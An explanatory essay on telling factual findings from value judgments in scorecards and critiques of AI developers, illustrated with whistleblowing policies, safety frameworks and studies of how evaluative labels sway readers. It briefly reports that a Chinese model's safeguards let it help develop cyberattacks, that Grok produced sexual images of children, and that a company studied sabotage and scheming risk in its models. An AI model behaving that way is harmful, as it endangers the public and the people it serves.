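# Separating Factual Description from Evaluation in Public Assessments of AI Developers

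## What public assessments of AI developers contain

Public assessments of AI developers are documents that describe how companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test, release and govern their AI models. Nonprofits, universities, government institutes, journalists and the companies themselves publish them. Most contain two kinds of statement. A finding is a factual statement about a developer that people with different values could check against the same source and agree on, for example that a company has put a certain policy on its website. An evaluation, or judgment, is a statement that something is good, bad, adequate or inadequate by some standard. Readers need both, but assessors often combine them in one sentence or number, so a reader who accepts the fact but not the standard cannot separate them.

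### The kinds of document

In a scorecard, an organisation grades several companies on the same list of items, called indicators. The Future of Life Institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts read a file of evidence on 37 indicators and gave nine companies letter grades in six areas. Anthropic scored highest, with 2.66 out of 4.3, and Mistral scored lowest, with 0.33. Other scorecards are narrower. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), by researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models with colleagues at MIT and Princeton, scored 13 companies on disclosure alone. The mean was 41 out of 100; IBM scored 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), produced for the nonprofit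 SaferAI, scored only safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, assess and limit severe risks from their AI models. The twelve companies' frameworks scored between 8% (Cohere) and 34% (Anthropic).

Descriptive comparisons cover similar material without grading it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, also covers twelve companies' frameworks. It identifies nine common elements, lists the frameworks that contain each one and quotes the relevant passages. Eight frameworks have conditions for halting development, and all twelve address accountability. Stelling and colleagues gave the median company 20% for risk governance. The two results are compatible because METR counted stated intentions to set up internal or external oversight, while the SaferAI team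 measured commitments against practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. METR also collects the policies on a page titled *Published company policies*, where it says that indexing a document does not endorse its substance.

A critique argues a case, usually about one company. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a Fortune commentary by three authors, concludes that the public should not take OpenAI's word. It cites a list of security incidents and OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers, one of whom had been a point of contact for an outside evaluator. OpenAI fired them two days after its president signed a White House accord under which AI companies would work with an independent auditor or evaluator. OpenAI says the three researchers mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute.

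Government evaluators usually test a company's models and don't assess its wider conduct. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found its overall capabilities similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. It also found that the model's safeguards allow it to help develop cyberattacks. CAISI called performance on safeguards and security "mixed" and put this verdict above the test results in the same list. CAISI (2026) and the UK's AI Security Institute jointly examined the cyber capabilities of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

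Companies also report on themselves, most commonly in a system card, or model card, which a company publishes with a model to report tests of the model's abilities, risks and safeguards. Some companies also write separate risk reports. Anthropic published one on the danger of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, and METR published an outside review of that report.

These documents draw on one another, so one author's judgment can become a source for another author's work. The Future of Life Institute took its evidence from system cards, news stories and a survey of the companies. Koch and his co-authors cite OpenAI's own paper for the statement that its model GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor.

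Different readers want different things from these assessments. Stelling and colleagues expect regulators to check frameworks against the law, investors to gauge their risk, firms that build on a model to learn what liabilities they might inherit, and civil society groups to find material for campaigns. Federal buyers are another audience. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, says an agreement with the General Services Administration will bring AI evaluation into government procurement. The wider public mostly learns the main findings from the press. AFP's *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think tank warns* (2026) reported the Future of Life Institute's ranking together with its verdict on the industry.

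### Six layers

Under their different formats, most assessments draw on the same six layers.

| Layer | What it holds | What the assessor decides there |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The document, test or testimony that the assessor consulted | Where to look and whom to believe |
| Finding | A factual statement that the assessor takes from the source | How to define the thing in question |
| Criterion | The standard for judging the finding, such as a legal duty, a company's own promise or the assessor's ideal | What a company ought to do |
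| Rating | The grade, percentage or point for one indicator or group of indicators | How well the finding meets the criterion |
| Aggregate score | The single number or letter that combines the ratings | How much each rating counts |
| Recommendation | The action that the assessor asks for | What should change, and what comes first |

Assessors first judge what is good or bad when they choose a criterion. Earlier choices, such as a search rule or a definition, can bias the result, but two people with opposed values can write down the rule or definition, apply it and get the same answer. Once a criterion is applied, people can agree on the facts and still disagree about the rating. A rubric, a written rule that sets which findings earn which rating, makes the step from criterion to rating repeatable but does not make the criterion right. An aggregate score requires another judgment because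 someone has to choose the weights, which are the share of the total that each indicator or group carries. A recommendation requires one more, because a company can fall short in many places and the assessor has to choose which to address.

Few documents use all six layers. METR's comparison stops at findings. Critics tend to go from findings to a conclusion without stating the criterion. Scorecards use every layer, so they are the best place to follow a single fact from one layer to the next.

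### One fact on its way up

A whistleblowing policy sets out how staff can report wrongdoing or danger, whom they can report it to, and what protection they get. One of the institute's 37 indicators is whether this policy is public.

The institute looked for a document that anyone can read for free and without a login. For Anthropic it found a policy on breaches of the company's safety framework, and for OpenAI a "Raising Concerns Policy" from January 2026. For the other seven companies it found codes of conduct, brief assurances, answers to its own survey, or nothing.

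The finding is that two of nine companies have published a whistleblowing policy. Someone who admires Anthropic and someone who distrusts it can follow the same links and reach the same count if they use the same definition and date. The date matters because the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025), from the previous edition, records no public policy at Anthropic. The definition matters more. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports insiders who want to report risks, welcomed the new policy in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), but called it partial because it covers only suspected breaches of the safety framework and leaves other misconduct to policies that Anthropic had not made public. An assessor who excludes partial policies could fairly report one company out of nine, while one who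 accepts a bare statement that a policy exists could report many more. Such a statement is enough for the lowest level of disclosure in AIWI's *AI Companies*, which all six companies in the table pass.

The institute gives companies credit for publishing their whistleblowing policies, on the grounds that a private policy can hide restrictive terms and that outside scrutiny improves both the policy and the culture around it. This criterion reflects the institute's own ideal, and other criteria are available. The passages the institute quotes from California's SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315 require an anonymous internal channel and protection from retaliation, but do not mention publication. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI gives publication on a company's website as one example of a healthy risk culture. The institute's highest tier requires much more, including the number of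 reports, their outcomes and whether staff trust the system. A company that only posts its policy therefore matches the EU example but falls far short of the institute's highest tier. AIWI's article implies that no AI company had published outcome figures of that kind by December 2025.

The reviewers gave one letter grade for the whole area of governance and accountability and did not grade this indicator separately. The area has four indicators, three of them about whistleblowing. In its rubric, a B means defined roles and accountability measures with minor gaps, and a C means basic mechanisms with limited clarity. Anthropic received a B and OpenAI a C, although the finding on publication is the same for both. Google DeepMind, which has published no policy, received a C-. Other evidence evidently influenced the grades, but readers cannot tell from the letters alone which evidence it was.

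The institute then averaged the six area grades into the overall score. It set no weights within an area, so each reviewer decided how much publication mattered, and outsiders can't tell how much it counted. If all four indicators in the area had counted equally, publication would make up one quarter of one sixth, or about 4%, of the overall score. Moving from F to A+ on publication would then raise a company's overall score by about 0.18 points. That is a small change, but it is larger than the 0.01-point gap between Z.ai in fifth place and Alibaba Cloud in sixth.

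In its key recommendations, the institute advises Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek to establish and publicise a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind, xAI and Mistral have not published one either, but the institute leaves this advice out of their key recommendations. That may be a sensible choice of priorities, though the index contains no reason for it. The institute also omits relevant detail from its advice to Alibaba Cloud. It states that there is no clear governance structure or whistleblowing channel, while the evidence sheet lists a code of ethics that directs employees to report to a compliance officer and promises no retaliation. That channel may not be clear enough, but there is no written criterion for what counts as "clear".

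### Published, good, accountable

Three claims about whistleblowing sit close together in assessments of this kind, and each needs its own evidence.

Saying that a company has published a whistleblowing policy states a fact, but calling the policy good is an evaluation. To judge quality, staff at the Future of Life Institute rated each company from 0 to 10 on 29 points drawn mostly from international standards, such as whether the policy covers former employees and whether a reporter gets an answer within three months. Google averaged 5.6 without a public policy, based on its survey answers, and OpenAI averaged 5.4 with one. Anthropic earned 4.7 in the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025), before its policy was public. Whether a policy is public therefore doesn't determine how good it is. The ratings also partly reflect disclosure, because a company gets 0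 on any point for which the staff found no information. A low rating can mean either that the policy is bad or that the company disclosed little about it.

Calling a developer accountable is a claim about its conduct, and no policy text can establish it. AIWI notes in its answers to common questions that a published policy does not guarantee strong protections, and that managers can ignore the procedure in even a strong policy or retaliate informally. The institute's reviewers found that the track records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match their policies. The mismatch was starkest at Meta, because it actively enforces a non-disparagement agreement against a former director. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral had no reported incidents, so some reviewers saw nothing to evaluate, while others gave weight to the absence of any known retaliation.

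The firings that Koch and his co-authors describe happened after the institute closed its evidence file on June 3, 2026. They don't affect the finding on publication, since OpenAI's policy was already public, and they may not change the rating of the policy's text. They do bear on accountability, but how much depends on whether the researchers broke company procedure or only did their jobs, which the two sides dispute. A writer could cite a true finding for saying that OpenAI "has whistleblower protections" or that it "punishes its safety staff", but both statements claim more than the findings support.

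People who assess AI companies already use a version of this distinction. Stelling and colleagues sort earlier studies of safety frameworks into "descriptive" assessments, such as METR's, and "evaluative" ones, such as the Future of Life Institute's index and SaferAI's own earlier ratings. These labels are useful, but they apply to whole documents, and most mixing of description and evaluation happens within a single document. The Future of Life Institute introduces its indicators to reviewers as "a collection of facts about the companies", but they include its staff's own 0-to-10 ratings of policy quality. A reviewer who relied on that description would have treated the staff's judgments as facts when grading. Removing the ratings would be a poor remedy, because regulators, investors and employees use scorecards partly to get a verdict they don't have time to work out themselves. Assessors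 therefore need a way to deliver that verdict while keeping all six layers visible, so that readers can trace each judgment back to its facts and its standard.

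## How to tell factual, evaluative and mixed statements apart

An assessor who wants to separate facts from judgments has to start with individual sentences, where the two first merge. Many sentences are plainly factual or plainly evaluative. Mixed statements are harder to classify because they are both, often through a single word. For example, a critic who writes that a company is "backsliding" reports that it dropped a promise and also blames it for doing so.

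### Three tests

Long sentences usually hold several claims, so it helps to break them up first. Three questions then sort each claim.

1. Would two people who disagree about acceptable AI risk still agree on whether the claim is true? Picture one reader who wants companies to stop building more powerful models and another who thinks the benefits justify the risk. Both have the same source in front of them.
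2. What observation would make the claim false? For a claim about a policy, it might be a clause in the text. If nobody can name an observation without first choosing a standard, the claim is an evaluation.
3. Can a plain description of the feature take the place of the loaded word? "Backsliding" might become "deleted its pledge to pause".

A factual statement passes the first two tests and contains no loaded word to replace in the third. An evaluative statement fails the first two until someone supplies a standard. The third test separates the factual part of a mixed statement from the evaluative part. When the loaded word is replaced, the two readers accept the plain description but still disagree about the rest.

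No test is reliable on its own. People with different views on AI risk can share a value, so their agreement doesn't prove that a statement is factual. They would condemn a chatbot that makes sexual images of children, as reviewers for the Future of Life Institute did over reports about xAI's Grok, but the condemnation is still a judgment. They can also disagree about a fact when the evidence is thin. The institute cites a reported link between Anthropic and a military strike on a school in Minab, and Anthropic's chief executive has said he does not know how the military used the company's system. Military records could show whether the link exists, so the claim is factual, though unproven.

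Attributed judgments are easy to misclassify. "Reviewers judged the plans entirely inadequate" is a factual statement about the reviewers, and a reader can accept it without sharing their view. The attribution needs checking like any other factual claim. In its key findings, the institute writes that "panelists" judged efforts by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta to be "entirely inadequate", but in its fuller discussion it attributes the phrase to one reviewer, who called Anthropic's mitigation plan "sensible but entirely inadequate".

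### Ten phrases sorted

The table applies the tests to ten phrases. "Removed", "weakened" and "score 0%" come from Stelling and colleagues, and the other seven come from the institute's 2026 index. A red team is a group of testers who attack a system to find its flaws.

| Phrase and subject | Would the two readers agree? | What would make it false? | Plain description | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
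| "removed unilateral pause commitments" (Anthropic) | Yes | A unilateral pledge to pause in the new version | None needed | Finding |
| "No internal or external audit function is described" (Google DeepMind's framework) | Yes | A passage on audits in the framework | None needed | Finding |
| "Solid evaluations" (Anthropic) | Only that the tests took place | No record of such tests | Tested whether models can do AI research alone and whether they scheme | Mixed |
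| "weak teeth" (safety frameworks) | Only on what is missing | Numerical thresholds, independent audits and a named decision-maker in every framework | Some frameworks lack one or more of these | Mixed |
| "walk-back" (Anthropic) | Only on the change | An unchanged pledge | Made its pledge to pause depend on competitors | Mixed |
| "backsliding" (Google DeepMind) | Only on the change, once they see both versions | An unchanged pledge | Old and new wording, side by side | Mixed |
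| "entirely inadequate" (Anthropic's mitigation plan) | No | Nothing, until someone defines "adequate" | None | Evaluation |
| "Remove leadership's ability to override the Safety Advisory Group" (OpenAI) | No | Nothing, though the power might turn out not to exist | Leadership can reject the group's advice | Recommendation that rests on a finding |
| "Weakened external red team commitment" (xAI) | Yes, if "weakened" means "promises less" | An equally firm promise in the new version | Dropped a promise of outside testing and now says it "may" share material with outside testers | Doubtful |
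| "score 0%" on internal audit (seven companies) | Mostly | A mention of internal audit in the framework | The framework does not mention internal audit | Doubtful |

"Removed", "walk-back" and "backsliding" all describe a company giving up a promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues use "removed", the plainest of the three, for Anthropic and add that the company published extensive reasons for the change. A reader who finds those reasons convincing can accept "removed" and perhaps "walk-back", but will reject "backsliding", which implies a lapse. The institute uses "walk-back" in its advice to Anthropic and "backsliding" in its advice to Google DeepMind, and readers can't tell from the two words whether Google DeepMind did something worse.

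The third test sometimes needs repeating. The institute explains "weak teeth" as meaning that frameworks sometimes lack "quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits, and clear decision authority". "Quantitative" is easy to check, but "genuinely independent" and "clear" are also loaded. A second round might replace "clear decision authority" with "names the person or body that decides on release". Anthropic's framework meets this version because it gives the final decision to the chief executive. Google DeepMind's refers only to "the appropriate governance function".

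Recommendations aren't true or false, but they usually depend on factual claims that are. The institute recommends removing the power of OpenAI's leadership to approve or reject what its Safety Advisory Group recommends. The leadership does have this power, so the advice has a true premise. The same evidence file records that a committee of OpenAI's board can reverse the leadership's decision, and a reader who knows this may find the advice less urgent.

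The two doubtful rows come from the more careful of the two documents. Stelling and colleagues compare xAI's old and new wording. In February 2025 the company committed to have outside red teams test its safeguards. By August it said only that it "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications. Both readers would agree that xAI promised less in August, but they might not agree that safety got worse. The SaferAI team allows that a company can simplify its public text while strengthening its internal practice. "Weakened" is therefore a factual description of xAI's commitment, but the change in wording doesn't prove that its practice weakened too.

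Whether a score states a fact about a company depends on the rubric. Anyone can confirm "Seven companies score 0%" in the published results, but that only shows that the scores were given. In SaferAI's rubric, 0% means that the framework does not mention the item at all. People who disagree about a company can still check this, so a score of 0% is close to a factual finding. Scores of 25% ("partially addressed") and 50% ("moderately addressed") are judgments. SaferAI concedes that reasonable evaluators might disagree on such scores, so it publishes the quotation and reasoning behind each one.

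### The objection that facts and values cannot be pulled apart

All three tests assume that describing something and judging it are different. The classic support is a passage in David Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume noticed that writers on morals move from sentences with "is" to sentences with "ought" without explaining the step. On the usual reading, purely factual premises never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, so the argument also needs a premise about values. For example, a writer who moves from "OpenAI's leadership can reject safety advice" to "OpenAI should end this" needs a premise like "people responsible for commercial success should not be able to overrule safety advisers", and stating that premise lets readers debate it.

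Some words seem to fall on both sides of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought". In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams called concepts such as treachery and courage "thick". The facts limit where people can apply them, but applying them normally also expresses praise or blame. "Good" and "right" are thin because they describe almost nothing. Assessments of AI companies are full of thick words. For example, saying that a company retaliated against an employee means both that it punished the employee for speaking up and that it was wrong to do so.

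In *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002), Hilary Putnam used words like "cruel" to attack the whole division between fact and value. A historian can write that a ruler was cruel and that the cruelty provoked a rebellion. The sentence explains an event, as a factual sentence does, but a person with no grasp of what is wrong with cruelty could hardly use the word. Putnam added that science itself relies on values such as coherence and simplicity to choose between theories. On this view, no description an assessor writes can be purely factual.

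John McDowell's "Non-Cognitivism and Rule-Following" (1981) bears on the third test. If a thick word were a neutral description with an attitude attached, someone who did not share or even understand the attitude could learn the description and apply the word correctly to new cases. McDowell doubted that this is generally possible, and "backsliding" illustrates the difficulty. It can't just mean "deleting a safety promise", since a company that replaces a promise with a stricter one has not backslid, and neither has a company that deletes a promise about a product it no longer sells. To sort new cases correctly, a person has to understand why safety promises matter and what it is to let people down by dropping one. Cases of backsliding may have nothing else in common that a neutral rule could capture.

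McDowell's argument succeeds against a strong version of the third test, in which the plain description has to mean the same as the loaded word. But an assessor only needs to name the features that led them to use the word in this case. A court may be unable to define "negligent" in neutral terms for every future case, but it can say that this driver drove at night, at twice the speed limit, without lights. People who would never agree on a general definition can still check those facts. Similarly, an assessor who writes "Google DeepMind backslid" can quote the old and new wording of its pledge, even if no neutral definition covers every case of backsliding.

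Values still decide which features make the list, as defenders of McDowell can reply. An account of Anthropic's change that omits the company's published reasons will make "backsliding" look more natural than an account that includes them. But as long as the list exists, a critic can point to such an omission. Putnam rejected only a dichotomy, an absolute division of all statements into two kinds. He accepted that people can distinguish facts from values for a particular purpose, and tracing a verdict back to its grounds is such a purpose.

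### How much evidence is enough

A second objection concerns sentences with no loaded words. Richard Rudner argued in the 1950s that scientists have to decide how much evidence they need before accepting a hypothesis, and that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People demand more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this problem inductive risk, because any conclusion that goes beyond the evidence might be wrong and the error can harm someone. Heather Douglas revived and extended the argument in *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009). In one of her examples, pathologists classified the same rat liver slides from a dioxin study differently on different readings. Classifying borderline slides as cancerous could overstate the danger, while classifying them as healthy could miss it.

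Whether an assessor should report that a company has no audit of its safety work depends partly on how bad each possible error would be. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence, that there is no audit. Reporting "no audit" when there is one does harm *A*, because it is unfair to the company. Failing to report a real gap does harm *M*, because it leaves the public unwarned. Reporting is the better choice when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *A*, or equivalently when *p* is above *A* / (*A* + *M*). If the two errors are equally bad, the assessor should report the gap at any probability above 50%. If a missed gap is nine times as bad as a false report, the threshold drops to 10%. Two assessors who weigh the errors differently could therefore agree on the evidence and the probability but disagree about whether to write "this company has no audit".

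Existing scorecards already reflect choices of this sort. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify what companies tell it and must assume official reports are truthful. This rule protects honest companies but also lets false claims earn credit. Stelling and colleagues count only what is in a company's framework, and they leave out research papers partly because a practice that Anthropic described in 2022 may since have stopped. Their rule excludes lapsed practices, but also current ones that a company never wrote into its framework. Inductive risk also helps explain why the institute's reviewers disagreed about companies with no reported retaliation.

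Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that experts should report probabilities and let other people decide what to accept. Rudner had already answered that choosing a probability also means accepting a claim, such as that the probability is 10% and not 30%. An assessor can't avoid this regress but can shorten it by making narrower claims. The institute writes in its summary that "Google DeepMind has no internal or external audit mechanism". This goes beyond the evidence, because the company may have an audit that it did not publish. The institute's evidence file supports the narrower claim that version 3.1 of the framework describes no audit. That claim leaves much less room for error, and anyone with the document can correct it in minutes if it is wrong.

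Some risk remains whenever an assessor has to go beyond a document, as with claims about retaliation or security. In these cases, the assessor can apply Douglas's rule that values may play an indirect role, by setting how much evidence is enough, but not a direct role, by standing in for evidence. The rule allows an assessor to write "we treat silence as absence, because a missed danger is worse than an unfair mark", but not "this company is irresponsible, so it probably has no audit".

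### Mixed claims and what to do with them

In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Anna Alexandrova discusses a case that inductive risk does not cover. Psychologists report that long commutes go with lower well-being. This claim is empirical, but measuring well-being requires deciding what it is for a life to go well. Alexandrova calls this a mixed claim, which she defines as a hypothesis about a cause or correlation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgment. Her term is narrower than "mixed statement", which also covers statements that use words like "backsliding" without asserting a cause or correlation. Assessments contain mixed claims in her sense too. Stelling and colleagues suggest that better frameworks could make AI substantially safer, "assuming Framework quality correlates with risk reduction". Researchers could test that correlation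 only after deciding what makes a framework good.

In *The Structure of Science* (1961), Ernest Nagel proposed a way to take the value judgment out of such claims. He distinguished appraising, which endorses an ideal and judges things by it, from estimating, which measures how far a thing has the features the ideal requires, and he argued that science should only estimate. Alexandrova shows that this amounts to making the claim conditional. For SaferAI's results, the conditional claim would be: "If a good framework is one that follows risk management practice in aviation and nuclear power, then Anthropic's is the best of the twelve." The permissive reader can accept this sentence and still think that aviation is the wrong model.

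Alexandrova objects that somebody has to choose what goes after the "if". Researchers can't adopt the community's view, because communities disagree, and they can't use every view, because there are too many. They could hand the choice to philosophers or elected officials, but decisions about values come up throughout the work. Researchers also learn things that bear on those decisions. Developmental psychologists think secure attachment matters to a child's well-being partly because they know what growing up in an institution does to orphans. Similarly, an assessor who has read a dozen frameworks has seen how companies use a phrase like "as appropriate", and has better grounds than most people for demanding firmer language.

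Her objection shows that "if" clauses cannot make an assessment value-free, but they are still useful. They let readers see which standard the assessor used, which is enough for traceability.

Alexandrova wants to keep mixed claims in science while guarding against two dangers. Researchers may fail to notice the values in their measures, which she calls inattention, or apply values that the people concerned have good reason to reject, which she calls imposition. She offers three rules. First, researchers should state the values their claim presupposes, which may take only a sentence in the methods section, and acknowledge that there are alternatives. Second, they should check whether the result holds across the competing standards, in which case the disagreement about values doesn't matter for that result. Third, if the result doesn't hold, they should consult the people affected, as Britain's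 Office for National Statistics did between 2010 and 2012, when it asked the public what a measure of national well-being should include.

The second rule is easy to apply to AI companies because several groups have already assessed the same firms by different standards. Anthropic comes first in both SaferAI's study of frameworks and the institute's broader index, so its lead doesn't depend on which of those two standards is used. The order of Google DeepMind and Meta does depend on the standard. Meta is slightly ahead in SaferAI's study, by 21% to 20%, but the institute puts Google DeepMind higher, as does AI Lab Watch, another rating project, which gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only explicit commitments, while the others also looked at matters such as safety research. A writer can report Anthropic's lead in these two assessments without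 much qualification, but needs to name the standard in any sentence that says Meta is ahead of Google DeepMind.

Public consultation is harder. Alexandrova would include researchers, users of the results and a sample of the people affected, but admits that such exercises are expensive and uncertain. Frontier AI might affect everyone, and few assessors could run a consultation on that scale. Any of them can still apply the first two rules.

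### Two hard words

"Transparent" is a thick word whose factual and evaluative parts can be separated fairly well. The institute credits Anthropic with "industry-leading transparency" because the company publishes both its system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user types anything) and a specification of how its models should behave. OpenAI publishes only a specification, xAI publishes only some system prompts, and the other six companies publish neither. Anthropic leads on these two items however a reader weights them, because it discloses everything the others do and more. The facts don't settle whether OpenAI or xAI ranks second, because that depends on whether a reader considers a specification more informative than a prompt.

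The assessment also changes under other standards of transparency. xAI scores 75% on SaferAI's criterion for public reporting about risks, the same as Anthropic and OpenAI, because xAI's framework promises a good deal of disclosure. But it gets a D in the institute's area for information sharing, and Stelling and colleagues note that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. "xAI is transparent" could therefore be a fair summary of the company's promises but a poor one of its conduct. The word is clear as long as the writer says which of the two it describes.

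"Safe" is much harder. One can start by replacing it with "unlikely to cause severe harm", but then "severe" needs a definition. The institute's evidence file gives the companies' own definitions. Anthropic's compliance framework sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths from a single incident, or $1 billion in damage. xAI's threshold is more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Google DeepMind gives no figure. A cyberattack that killed 500 people would therefore meet Anthropic's and xAI's thresholds but not OpenAI's. Anthropic also uses "catastrophic risk" in a second document for much more extreme events, so even when describing one company's usage, a writer needs to cite the right document.

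These figures cover only how bad an event would be. Anyone who calls a model safe must also say how likely such an event may be before the risk becomes unacceptable. Stelling and colleagues found that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they will tolerate, and that most use words like "acceptable" without saying what would meet or breach the standard. An assessor can still report which dangers a company tested for, the results, and the severity threshold the company set, and the two readers could agree on all of that. Anyone who then calls the model safe or unsafe has to supply the missing risk tolerance and present it as their own judgment.

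## What mixed reporting does to readers' conclusions

Experiments suggest that many readers can't separate facts from judgments for themselves, and that a judgment placed beside a fact changes what people conclude from it. The studies covered health care, cancer research, investment funds and political news. None of them used grades of AI companies, so applying their results to AI scorecards is an extrapolation.

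### Words beside numbers

*Bringing Meaning to Numbers* (Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues, 2008) describes four studies with students, working-age adults and elderly people. All participants saw numerical quality scores for health plans or hospitals, and half also saw labels saying how good or bad each score was. Although the scores were identical, the labels changed people's preferences and the weight they gave to each kind of information.

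Slides by Peters on the National Cancer Institute website (2020) give figures for one of the health-plan experiments. The two plans with the best quality scores charged slightly more per doctor's visit than similar plans, for example $12 instead of $10. When people saw only numbers, 35% chose one of these two plans. Adding lines that divided the scores into unnamed categories made almost no difference (36%), but 53% chose one of the two plans when the categories had evaluative names. The difference between 35% and 53% is barely statistically significant (p is about 0.045), so the true effect could be much smaller than 18 points.

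Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues concluded in a 2009 article in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: Applied* that labels work at least partly by attaching a feeling to a number that would otherwise evoke little feeling. They also tested whether labels distract people from the numbers. People who saw labels recalled the quality scores about as well as people who did not, but their memory for costs was worse. In a reaction-time test, those who saw labels could report feelings about the options more readily than thoughts.

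Later experiments measured attention directly. Tiede, Bjälkebring and Peters (2022), in *Numeracy, numeric attention, and number use in judgment and choice*, hid each piece of product information behind a box that opened only while the cursor was on it. In the first experiment, 548 people recruited online rated products such as washing machines from 0 to 6. Raising a product's most important attribute from "bad" to "excellent" added about 1.3 points to its rating when people saw only numbers, and about 2 points when they also saw labels. The time they spent on the numbers fell from 4.7 seconds per product to 2.6 when labels were shown. In a later experiment, in which 399 people chose between pairs of products, it fell from 4.1 seconds to 2.1. In a smaller version with 187 people, the drop was too slight to rule out chance.

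So the information had more influence on people who looked at the numbers for about half as long. That may be efficient, since anyone who has read that 400 kWh a year is "fair" has less reason to study the figure. But more then depends on where somebody drew the line between "fair" and "good". In the choice experiments, reviewers' scores of 53 and 67 both counted as "fair" and a score of 71 counted as "good", so scores 14 points apart shared a label while scores 4 points apart did not. People with stronger numerical skills relied more on the numbers when numbers and labels favored different products.

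### Favourable wording around the same result

Evaluative words can also influence experts reading about their own field. Medical researchers use "spin" for wording that makes a trial's results look better than they are. In the SPIIN trial, which Isabelle Boutron and colleagues published in 2014, 300 clinicians each read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not statistically significant. Half read a version with spin, and half read one that the researchers had rewritten to remove it. The clinicians then rated the treatment and the trial on scales from 0 to 10.

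The systematic review *‘Spin’ in published biomedical literature* reports that clinicians who read the spin rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). They also rated the trial 0.59 points less rigorous and were 0.77 points more interested in reading the full article. The lower score for rigour suggests that some of them noticed a problem, but the group still rated the treatment as more beneficial on average. These averages can't show whether the clinicians who doubted the trial were the same ones who believed in the treatment.

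The effect is modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The study also measured clinicians' opinions of an abstract, not how they treated patients. Only two of the 35 reports in the review examined spin's effect on readers; most research on spin counts how often it occurs. Some evidence suggests that trained readers overlook spin. *The presence of spin in systematic reviews focused on diabetic neuropathy* cites a study in which peer reviewers failed to identify spin in nearly 80% of the papers they reviewed, and 15% of reviewers asked authors to add spin.

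Scorecard phrases such as "solid evaluations" and "weak teeth" may affect readers similarly, but SPIIN tested only favourable wording. Unfavourable wording might have a larger or smaller effect.

### Symbols that move money

The strongest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns investment funds. In March 2016 Morningstar, a financial research company, began to rate more than 20,000 mutual funds on sustainability. It averaged published scores for the companies each fund owned, ranked the fund against others of its type and gave it one to five globes. The top 10% received five globes and the label "High", and the bottom 10% received one globe and "Low". Each fund's page also showed the underlying score and percentile rank in smaller type.

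*Do Investors Value Sustainability?* (Hartzmark and Sussman, 2019) used the launch as a natural experiment. The ratings repackaged already public information, and funds that would later receive one or five globes had attracted similar amounts of money before the launch. Over the next 11 months, five-globe funds took in about 4% of their size and one-globe funds lost about 6%. The paper estimates that the ratings brought $24–32 billion into five-globe funds and drove $12–15 billion out of one-globe funds. The ratings had no clear effect on funds with two, three or four globes.

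Investors who cared about sustainability could also see each fund's score and percentile rank, but most apparently ignored them. Once Hartzmark and Sussman accounted for the globes, neither measure predicted where money went. They also compared funds just above and below the cut-offs. In June 2016, for example, Morningstar ranked 265 funds in one emerging-markets category and gave the top 26 five globes. The 26th and 27th funds in such a list are nearly the same, but across the market, falling just below the five-globe line cost a fund about 0.6% of its assets a month. Falling just into the one-globe group cost about 0.4%. Investors did respond to rank at the very bottom, where funds in the worst three percentiles lost more than other one-globe funds.

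Investors who bought five-globe funds may have chosen reasonably, since someone who wants a sustainable portfolio and has little time can follow a summary. The second part of the study is more concerning, because people also took the sustainability rating as a sign of higher returns and lower risk. Hartzmark and Sussman showed three funds to 269 business students and 576 people recruited online, and randomly varied which fund had one, three or five globes. On seven-point scales, the students expected a five-globe fund to perform about 0.4 points better than a one-globe fund and rated it about 0.6 points less risky. In the online group, both differences were about 0.8 points.

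Actual returns didn't support this. Five-globe funds earned less than one-globe funds in every comparison the researchers ran. Several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance, though, and 11 months is a short time to judge a fund. Investors may also have moved money partly because Morningstar promoted the launch, so the long-run effect of such a rating could be weaker. The paper discloses that Morningstar supplied the data and that Sussman sat on one of its advisory boards.

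Readers also gave the word "sustainability" their own meaning. In a survey of 482 people, 79% said it covers the environment, but no other item reached 50%. Morningstar's measure also covered social issues and corporate governance. Many investors may therefore have acted on a standard that Morningstar had not used, and the same could easily happen with a grade for "safety".

### Can readers separate the two themselves?

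Surveys about political news suggest that readers have trouble telling facts from opinions even when each comes in a separate sentence. Pew Research Center's *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018) asked 5,035 American adults to sort five factual statements and five opinions. A claim could count as factual even if it was inaccurate. Most people got at least three out of five right in each set, but random guessing would achieve that half the time in either set. People were also more likely to call a statement factual when it favoured their side. For example, 37% of Democrats and 17% of Republicans classed as factual the opinion that a $15 minimum wage is "essential" for the economy.

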